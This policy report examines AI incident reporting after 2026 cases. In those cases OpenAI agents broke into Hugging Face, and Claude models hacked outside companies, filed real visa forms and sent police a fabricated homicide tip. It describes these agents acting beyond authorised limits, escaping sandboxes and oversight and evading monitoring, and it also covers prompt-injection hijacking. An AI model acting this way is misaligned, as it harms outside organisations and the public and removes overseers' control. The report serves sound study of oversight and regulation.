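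Hugging Face went to law enforcement about its breach before it knew that OpenAI was involved, so it is hard to believe that this incident was a publicity stunt. Out-Law reported that some commentators had wondered whether the companies' disclosures that summer were a stunt to show off their products.

OpenAI had received several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal system. It took the system offline, made some fixes, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for handling incidents understood what the agents' messages meant.

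These were near-misses. An outside body that collected such reports might have asked OpenAI about them before the agents reached Hugging Face. It might just as easily have recorded them without following up, as OpenAI's own staff more or less did. But a body that received similar reports from several companies would have had a better chance of seeing a pattern.

OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examine the breach. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the warnings in May and June.

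OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, about the breach. A spokesperson also said that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The spokesperson did not name these authorities, so they may have included CAISI or AISI.

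### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records, starting on 23 July. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the incidents.

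Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the test environment had left them online. At least at first, the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. One model carried on after recognising that its target was a real company, while another stopped its attack when it realised the same about its own target.

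In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The first review had missed it, and Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for a planned independent investigation by METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

The January incident shows a weakness in what Narayan told Parliament in March. He had relied on cooperation with developers and named Anthropic as an example. One of Anthropic's models had already broken into outside systems by then, but the company could not have told AISI because it did not know. A legal duty to report would have helped only if it had also required the company to look for such incidents.

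Anthropic also changed its explanation of what had gone wrong. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued their task recklessly. An incident report filed within days would have contained the milder explanation, which Anthropic later rejected. Early reports are still useful, but someone needs to follow them up.

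It is less clear which governments Anthropic told. Its July post names no public body. The news report *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a European Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before going public.

On 10 August, US Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues in Congress wrote to Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked Anthropic how often its models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, and whether it had told any government body. In a follow-up letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic's reply did not address this. He was also dissatisfied with OpenAI's reply, and was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation into the Hugging Face breach (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency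 About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it, and when | When it became public | Public bodies told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tests | 25–28 July | AISI, on 28 July | 4 August | NCSC and other UK authorities |
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own models on 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face) and 21 July (OpenAI) | Law enforcement, the EU's AI Office and others that OpenAI did not name |
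| Anthropic's first three | From April | Anthropic, by 24 July | 30 July | European Commission, according to one of its officials |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | Anthropic, in August | September | Unclear |

All three organisations published within about a week of discovering their first incidents, but the time they took to discover them varied far more. AISI noticed after three days, OpenAI 11 days after the agents escaped on 8 July, and Anthropic about three months after the earliest of its first three incidents.

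### Why no duty clearly applied

The most relevant American law in force is California's SB 53. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face breach might meet some of these conditions, but doubted that it met them all. KQED reported that the law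 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That is too simple, because the exclusion is for tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. Jonathan Snow, the Office of Emergency Services' deputy director for homeland security, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering these events, but lawyers disagree about whether it does. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA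 Piper, 2025). Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, argue that the Hugging Face breach may not qualify because it did none of these things. They note that the Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. It is also disputed whether the Act covers models that escape from a test before release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house exempts it from the law.

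According to Fischer and Presta, no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such events. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, but their laws use essentially the same definition as California's. The British cyber bill is about providers of essential services, so it would probably not have covered a test at an AI company in California, even with Mohamed's amendments. In October 2026, US agencies published guidance asking for reports of agents that act without instruction, and that autumn the UK considered making incident reports compulsory.

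### Chance and goodwill

AISI was supposed to study loss of control, but it could count on learning about an incident only if it happened on AISI's own computers. It depended on chance or goodwill to hear about any others.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a lot of information. OpenAI published a detailed timeline that included its own missed warnings, and Anthropic released the transcript of the incident that worried it most. Arnold and Llerena point out that existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. If the breach had met California's threshold, the state might have received a much less useful report than the one now public.

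Chance mattered at least as much, because Hugging Face happened to catch the intruder and announced the attack before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start its search. Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be too harsh, but Anthropic had gone about six months without noticing the January incident. If Hugging Face had been less alert, the public might have first heard of any of this from AISI's report of 4 August.

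Companies have been slower to disclose other incidents. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general inbox for the public. It later apologised for the delay. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

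A company that wants to report an incident still needs to know where to send it and what to include. California has an online portal that both developers and members of the public can use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The portal is for incidents that meet the state's definition. OpenAI has asked California to toughen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

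In Europe, it is clear who should receive incident reports but not which incidents must be reported. OpenAI filed a formal report about an incident involving a hijacked German wiki, even though it caused no damage, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission told Euractiv that it had received no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026).

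The AI Office can at least press AI companies for more information. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, and sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, and asked both companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). AISI and CAISI could ask the same questions, but neither can legally require an answer.

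Reports made to a regulator could still reach the institutes. SB 53 allows California to pass incident reports to the federal government, according to the text on Counsel Stack, so CAISI could receive them. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to share information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements, as Arnold and Llerena note, so AISI could receive information too. Neither law requires this sharing.

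## October 2026: US agencies ask for reports of agents acting without instruction

In October 2026 the US government began asking AI developers to report when an AI agent acts without instruction. The White House called disclosure mandatory but named no penalty for failing to disclose. A week later, three agencies published voluntary guidance that defines what to report. The definition covers most misalignment incidents, even those that affect nobody outside the company, but leaves out bias and almost all chatbot harm. One of the three agencies is the US institute, which took its third name that autumn, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It now has a role in receiving incident reports, which it does not seem to have had under either earlier name.

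### From a visa form to a White House demand

Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) cites a department official who said the model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. The official said the model had not compromised any of the department's systems.

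Anthropic told Philadelphia police about the false tip on 8 October and published a report on this and several other incidents the next day. It had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The tip, dated 18 July, ended up in spam and never reached investigators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message and reports that the police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

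Other Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers and got around restrictions to reach data that the owners charged for. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

The White House responded on 9 October through its Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that President Trump had created five days earlier. In a statement to Axios, the Force required AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm. It also told them to cooperate with law enforcement and said the requirement was "not optional", according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026). *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) presented the statement as a more active stance by the administration.

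The government had learned of the visa forms because Anthropic volunteered the information. Other companies could conclude that coming forward early is safer, or that it leads to a demand from the White House and a complaint from the police.

### How binding are the requests?

The Force described disclosure as a national security obligation, but Aydogan notes that it specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty. It also had no reporting process yet. At its first formal meeting, the Force assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design one, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

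The joint guidance came out the next day, 16 October. CAISSI wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. All ten of its recommended practices are voluntary, including notifying the government. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies published it after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations.

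A third scheme would be properly mandatory. CISA has been preparing a rule under CIRCIA, a 2022 law that requires critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents. The rule was still waiting for White House review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Meanwhile, CISA had expanded its existing incident form to record more detail from ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques. An AI agent can use those techniques too, but a form built around them will probably record more about how the agent broke in than about why it did.

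| Request | Status | Enforcement | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force's demand, 9 October | Called mandatory | None specified | Federal officials, through a process that Michael is to design |
| Joint guidance, 16 October | Voluntary | None | NIST (home of CAISSI), NSA and CISA |
| CIRCIA rule | Will be mandatory for critical infrastructure companies | Not yet in force | CISA |

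In early November, Hoefer said the government was still building its reporting system. It is unclear whether Michael had settled on a form, a deadline or an address by December. Until he does, a company that wants to obey the Force must report without being told how. The agencies have explained how to report to them, but they don't require it.

### What is a control incident?

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an event in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by their operator.

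An agent is an AI system that can take in information from its environment and act on its own towards a goal someone has given it. It is usually a generative model plus software that lets the model use tools, such as a web browser. A chatbot that can only reply to messages probably doesn't qualify, but the same model does if it controls a browser.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act as it did. In a footnote, the agencies count an agent's actions as instructed if it obeys a prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent will read). They treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. The operator wants none of these actions, but counting them as instructed separates agents that go wrong by themselves from agents that somebody else is steering. A company can deal with a hijacked agent partly by keeping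 attackers out, but that would not have stopped the visa applications.

The limits that the agent breaks can be "explicit or implicit", so the operator need not have written them down. This is sensible, because in July AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, and a definition restricted to written rules might not have covered what they did. But it also means the operator has to work out after the event what it had implicitly forbidden.

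The limits must also be intended to define the scope of the agent's task or to ensure that humans can oversee it. Breaking a company's other rules for its AI systems, such as those on politeness, accuracy or fairness, is not a control incident unless the agent also went beyond its task or escaped oversight.

"Significant" is the vaguest term. The agencies say that severity depends on what the agent did and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company, but they list severity scores as future work. For now, each organisation is supposed to set its own criteria. A company worried about its reputation could choose strict criteria and report very little.

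The event can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. This is the biggest difference from California's SB 53, which mostly requires actual harm. The agencies are concerned with whether the operator has lost control, which can happen entirely on its own computers. For example, OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's internal systems in early July, several days before OpenAI agents compromised Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company had been harmed at that point, but the takeover was probably already a control incident under the October definition.

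A control near-miss is an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one. For example, staff might notice that an agent has found an unguarded route to the internet and close it before the agent goes through. The OECD's equivalent is an event that nearly caused harm, which is a later stage than nearly losing control. Hoefer argues that a collection of near-misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing.

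The agencies describe their definition inconsistently. In its press release, NSA (2026) says that control incidents involve significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". Taken literally, this would exclude an agent that took over a developer's internal test system without any wider effect. It would also include an agent hijacked by an attacker, because the user did not intend its actions. The guidance is more precise and all three agencies wrote it, so companies should follow its wording, though a busy security team may read only the press release.

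### Why the AI system is the source and not the target

US cybersecurity law already defines an incident as an event that endangers information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that breaks or threatens to break the law or security policies. Information or a system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident.

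One event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. In a report, Hugging Face could have said what the intruder had reached, but only OpenAI could have explained what its agents had been told to do and how they had got out.

Other control incidents have little to do with computer security. NIST, NSA and CISA give examples such as an agent that moves physical machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without authorisation. If an agent overpaid a supplier from an account it was allowed to use, a security team might find nothing wrong with the computers, so existing cyber reporting channels would be a poor place to report it.

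The boundary is unclear because the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident includes breaches of a company's acceptable use policies. An agent could therefore cause such an incident by ignoring those policies, even if it damages nothing. The label a company picks matters less than whether it mentions that the agent acted without instruction.

### Telling the government and the public

The last three of the ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer writes that the guidance creates channels for sharing information about control incidents and near-misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. He lists other steps the agencies want companies to take, including preserving evidence, reconstructing what the agents did and analysing the root cause. These steps would produce a far better record than existing state laws require.

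The agencies also advise each company to open a channel for outsiders to report control incidents to it. Such a channel could have helped in July, although Hugging Face did not at first know whose agent had attacked it.

It is debatable whether the October guidance amounts to incident reporting. At NIST's May workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, distinguished incident reporting from information sharing. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes information sharing as a continuing exchange for collective learning, and incident reporting as formal notification of a designated government body. The October guidance falls between the two, since it has designated recipients and a defined kind of event, but participation is voluntary.

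Companies have good reason to hesitate. As Hoefer points out, a candid report may set out what failed, when staff found out and which safeguards fell short. That would help other developers, but also a prosecutor or someone suing the company. US aviation's confidential scheme protects the people who report. The Force did roughly the opposite when it demanded disclosure and cooperation with law enforcement in the same statement. If Michael wants to hear about near-misses, he will probably have to offer companies some protection.

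A voluntary public report can be quite informative about a model and still leave out whom it affected. Anthropic's October report did not name the systems its models had affected. A State Department official revealed that the department's systems were among them. Philadelphia's police likewise supplied the date of the false tip and said what had happened to it.

### Applying the definition to five cases

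The agencies have not ruled on any of these cases. The answers below are judgements based on the agencies' definition, and the one about the police tip is the least certain.

| Case | Control incident? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Visa forms sent to the real site | Yes, very probably | The agent left the practice environment that defined its task |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Probably | "Implicit" limits, since the instructions did not rule out submitting forms |
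| Agent hijacked by a hidden prompt | No | An attacker directed it, so its actions were not "uninstructed" |
| Chatbot encouraging self-harm | Almost certainly not | It is usually not acting as an agent, or escaping its task or oversight |
| Biased hiring tool | No, in the ordinary case | It stays within its task and under oversight |

The visa case fits almost every part of the definition. Nobody told the model to file a real application, and the practice copy showed where its task was supposed to end. The only real doubt is whether the actions were significant, because the applications were incomplete and the department processed none. But the model filed applications 20 times on a live government service, and a more complete one might have gone further. Hoefer also thinks the episode looks much like the incidents the agencies describe.

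The police tip is a harder case. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But it had also told the model to carry out tasks on whatever pages it found, and it admitted that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The better reading is that inventing evidence about a homicide was outside the implicit scope of the task, because no reasonable operator would expect to have to forbid it, though one could argue that the model was just following bad instructions. The tip also seems significant, even though it went to spam, because a false lead can waste detectives' time or point them towards an innocent person.

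Hoefer reports that Anthropic discovered the July tip in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip, so a rule requiring immediate disclosure would have shortened it by a week or two at most.

The footnote rules out the hijacked agent unless it goes further than its attacker intended. Suppose a hidden prompt tells an agent to copy one file, and the agent also deletes the security logs without being told to. The agencies say only that instructed actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, so the deletion might still count. The hijacking itself is a cybersecurity incident, which a company could report to CISA. Hoefer also says the Force is interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, so its process might cover the case.

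A chatbot that encourages self-harm can do far more damage than the visa forms did, but it probably doesn't count under the guidance. It does harm through conversation, and most such chatbots are not carrying out a multi-step task with tools. The company can usually still read the conversation and shut the system down. The chatbot may break its maker's rules on safe content, and "task scope" could be stretched to include those rules. But the guidance is aimed mainly at organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and a companion app that a teenager confides in is very different from those agents. If an agent contacted a vulnerable person without anyone asking it to, the unauthorised contact would probably count, whatever the agent said.

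The hiring tool's bias is not a control incident, which is surprising because the bias is uninstructed in the everyday sense. The employers never asked the tool to mark down older applicants. But ranking CVs is its job, and the employers can see the rankings and overrule them. The tool may break an employer's policy against discrimination, but that policy governs how to do the task fairly, not what the task is. A hiring agent could still cause a control incident if its operator told it to use only the CVs and it searched online for the applicants' ages. The search would count as the incident even if the agent treated the applicants fairly.

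### The broader report from NIST's workshop

Two weeks later, NIST published a second document on AI incidents, with a different scope. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published as Internal Report 8621 (IR 8621), describes the May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants. The report examines attacks on AI systems as well as harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions".

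The report is broader because it includes people who use AI to do harm, attackers who target AI systems, and failures by systems that are not agents. The hijacked agent is clearly in its scope, and so is a chatbot whose malfunction leads it to encourage self-harm, an example from NIST and CAISI's slides in May. The biased hiring tool probably is too, if malfunction includes working less fairly than it should.

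Other speakers in May also raised risks beyond agents that escape. In-Q-Tel (2026) listed both discrimination and "unauthorized decisions" as unintentional AI failures. The October definition would cover many unauthorised decisions but not discrimination. Google's emerging risks included fake nude images of people who had not consented, and agents that act on their own wrong conclusions. Such images could count as a control incident only if an agent made them unprompted, because a person who makes them is misusing a model.

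The October guidance is broader in one respect, though, because a control incident need not involve an attack or harm, while NIST describes the workshop report in terms of attacks and harms. The visa applications did no known harm, so they fit the October definition better. Collecting all five cases would require both scopes.

The two documents also have different uses. IR 8621 records what participants said about current practice and its shortcomings, and NIST does not use it to request reports. Its suggested future work includes updating NIST's guidelines on responding to cyber incidents, improving how organisations share information, and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. That work could eventually lead to a channel for reporting chatbot harm or bias, but by early November NIST had written specific reporting practices only for agents that act without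 instruction.

This fits the national security emphasis Lutnick gave the institute in June 2025, although he had not mentioned American AI agents escaping control. The summer's hacking incidents probably did more than his instructions to bring such agents to the agencies' attention. Agents that break into companies and submit forms to government websites are easier to see as a security problem than a chatbot that harms its users one at a time, even if the chatbot harms more people.

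### Can CAISSI handle the reports?

CAISSI would be well placed to analyse control incidents because it tests advanced models and has agreements with the companies that make them. The NSA and CISA are much larger, but their expertise is mainly in attackers and defences. When an agent goes wrong with no attacker involved, somebody has to examine the model and ideally reproduce what it did.

CAISSI has little money for this. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Reading reports is fairly cheap, but investigating them is not. Johnson writes that many researchers at AI companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of escapes like the summer's. If companies reported even a few hundred, CAISSI could probably study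 only a handful in depth. It would also have to keep testing new models.

CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a leader. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also serving as CAISSI's acting director. Other staff have left too. Companies may hesitate to confide an embarrassing failure if they do not know who will be in charge of the information in six months.

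CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It did help write the October guidance, but a reporting scheme depends on the recipient telling others what it has learned. If CAISSI noticed that agents from three companies had escaped in the same way, it could warn developers privately, but outside researchers and the public would have no way to tell whether it had noticed.

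The last concern is CAISSI's independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, so the details of the arrangement are unclear. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring it more attention and money, which it badly needs.

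Both could happen. The White House connection may change incident reporting less than it first appears, because the Force has already demanded that companies disclose incidents to the federal government. The larger risk is that officials use a report to argue for or against a particular company. Like NASA in aviation, CAISSI cannot punish those who report to it, which should help it earn their trust. But this will help less if companies expect their reports to reach someone who can punish them.

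## Autumn 2026: the UK considers compulsory incident reports

In early December 2026 the UK still had no law that specifically required AI developers to report incidents. The government had said in October that it would consider how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near-misses. In November a House of Commons committee called the absence of mandatory reporting a critical gap, and twelve days later the prime minister said developers should report incidents quickly. Ministers had not announced who would have to report, to which body or by when. They were mainly concerned about AI agents that escape human control, so any reporting duty they create will probably leave out bias and most chatbot harm.

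### The science committee asks what the rules are

On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Narayan had recently become minister for AI, a post that now came with a seat at cabinet. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether Narayan thought they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. She asked for a reply by 18 September.

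Three days later Narayan made a written statement to Parliament about the summer's incidents, but did not answer her question about reporting. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, stressed that all the incidents happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. He thought existing security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them.

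This is reassuring only about the incidents Narayan knew of. He relied on what OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had chosen to publish, and a government that relies on voluntary publication can't tell whether similar failures have happened in ordinary use.

Narayan's main new commitment was £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a government team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents. He did not explain how the team would learn of incidents. He also promised to consider clearer protections against autonomous AI in the government's framework for assessing cyber defences, in a forthcoming statutory code of practice, or in technical guidance from the NCSC. AISI would supply evidence for that work. None of these commitments would require anyone to report an incident.

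He added that the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. That is a good reason not to rely only on rules for potential victims, because Hugging Face could have followed every rule and still not known about the warnings OpenAI's staff had seen in May and June.

Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had also written to Narayan about AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left compulsory reporting possible without promising it. The government had sounded firmer in July 2025, when Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, told Parliament that it "will bring forward AI legislation", as its election manifesto had promised.

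### What the government offered in October

The UK government announced a package of AI measures on 12 October, three days after the White House demanded that AI companies disclose incidents. The British announcement was much more tentative. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers would consider stronger protections through "the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill regime", for example in how "serious AI incidents and near misses can be identified and reported". The Cabinet Office did not define "serious", give a deadline or say who would receive the reports. It said the government would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them".

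The word "operators" suggests that the government meant the providers of essential services that the bill is meant to regulate. The Cabinet Office mentioned hospitals and utilities, and said the risks included autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. Under such a rule, a hospital might have to report an AI agent that tried to delete patient records, even if a nurse stopped it in time. Such reports would be valuable because the summer's disclosures lacked evidence about agents in ordinary use.

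But the bill might not reach the companies that build the agents. It would cover data centres, where AI developers run their tests, but the operator of a data centre normally can't see what a customer's model is doing, so it would have little to report. To require OpenAI to report something like the Hugging Face breach, the government would probably need to extend the bill to AI developers or pass a separate law.

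In February Narayan opposed amendments that would have put some AI near-misses into the same bill, saying they gave AI "undue priority". In May an MP asked about changing the bill to deal with vulnerabilities linked to AI, and the minister promised only to keep it under review, as Westminster Brief records. By October, though, the government was considering something close to the amendments Narayan had opposed.

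Narayan (2026) gave a speech the same day at Imperial College London, titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first factory inspectors. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The first four inspectors were responsible for thousands of mills.

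AISI has the opposite problem. Narayan said it had over a hundred technical experts, but it has no law to enforce.

He also spoke about "new social harms", giving examples that the government was addressing with bans. It had banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and had announced a social media ban for under-16s. A ban can prevent harm without anyone collecting reports of it, but ministers must know what to ban, and for chatbots much of that information is still in private conversations and court files.

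Under the package, AISI and the NCSC were to study how the country should respond when AI agents go wrong, because such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. AISI could do this planning without receiving any incident reports.

### The business committee's ten gaps

Byrne's committee opened an inquiry into AI the day after Narayan's speech. It heard first from former employees of AI companies and other researchers. According to its *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), later witnesses included policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, followed by AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and two senior officials. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee said it would judge the protections proposed for the cyber bill against the evidence it heard, including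 evidence on how companies report incidents.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The report identifies ten "critical gaps" in the UK's framework for AI safety, the sixth of which is "Absence of mandatory incident reporting". The committee called AISI's work "invaluable" but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. It said this cooperation "does not guarantee" that AISI will see new models before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

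The summer's incidents support this, since the only one AISI saw first-hand was its own. The committee also argued on economic grounds that people would not adopt AI widely unless they trusted it, and that agents breaking out of tests and accessing government systems had damaged that trust.

Several of the other gaps would affect how well a reporting duty worked. The first is that the government has not defined acceptable harms or set thresholds for risk. Without these, a company required to report "serious" incidents would have to decide for itself which ones are serious, which is also the main weakness of the US guidance of 16 October. The committee wanted the government to make these decisions and answer to Parliament for them. That will be difficult because experts do not agree on the dangers. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, that disagreement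 continues about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

The second gap is that no law gives the government access to models. Suppose a developer reports that its agent disabled a monitoring tool and blames a badly written instruction. To check this, someone outside the company would need to run the same model with a better instruction. If the developer can refuse access, whoever receives the report has to rely on the developer's explanation. Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents within about two months, so first accounts can be wrong even when a company is trying to be open.

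The committee also found that whistleblowers have too little protection. This matters especially for near-misses, which often only a few employees know about. A legal duty to report would do little if a company's managers decided that a warning was not worth reporting. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar judgment in June, when they decided that an alert was no reason to stop a test. An employee who disagreed with such a decision would need a safe way to tell somebody outside the company.

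The hardest problem may be enforcing reporting duties on foreign companies. The committee acknowledged that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Parliament could still impose duties on companies that do business in Britain, but it would struggle to check what happened during a test in California. Reporting would also be difficult for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their developers often have no way of knowing what the models do after release.

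Partly for this reason, the committee suggested that five approaches might be necessary: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It asked the government to explain how these would fit together.

### Would the reports include chatbots and bias?

The committee gave its clearest examples of reportable incidents in September, before taking evidence. In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), it said it might ask the companies whether they accepted mandatory reporting of "serious safety incidents". Its examples were deceptive behaviour, circumvention of safeguards, unauthorised replication and signs that human control may be failing. These are mostly misalignment incidents at the companies that build the most advanced models.

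Read generously, this list could cover some chatbot harms. A chatbot that insists to a lonely user that it is a real person is being deceptive. A teenager who gets advice on suicide by claiming to be writing a novel has circumvented a safeguard. But the committee was addressing four of the largest developers, and its questions were about security. The list would be hard to apply to a small company's companion app that agrees with a user's delusions while working as designed.

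Bias does not fit at all. A hiring tool that marks down older applicants need not deceive anyone or escape control.

In its November report, the committee treated people's rights mostly as a matter of redress. The digital rights framework would provide "protections and remedies", and a separate gap concerns liability. A rejected applicant might get a better chance to challenge a decision, but only people who already suspect that something went wrong would seek a remedy, and the government might not learn how often it happened. The duty to prevent harm could do more for chatbot users because it would give companies a reason to look for harm. Companies could still keep the results to themselves unless the law also required them to report what they found.

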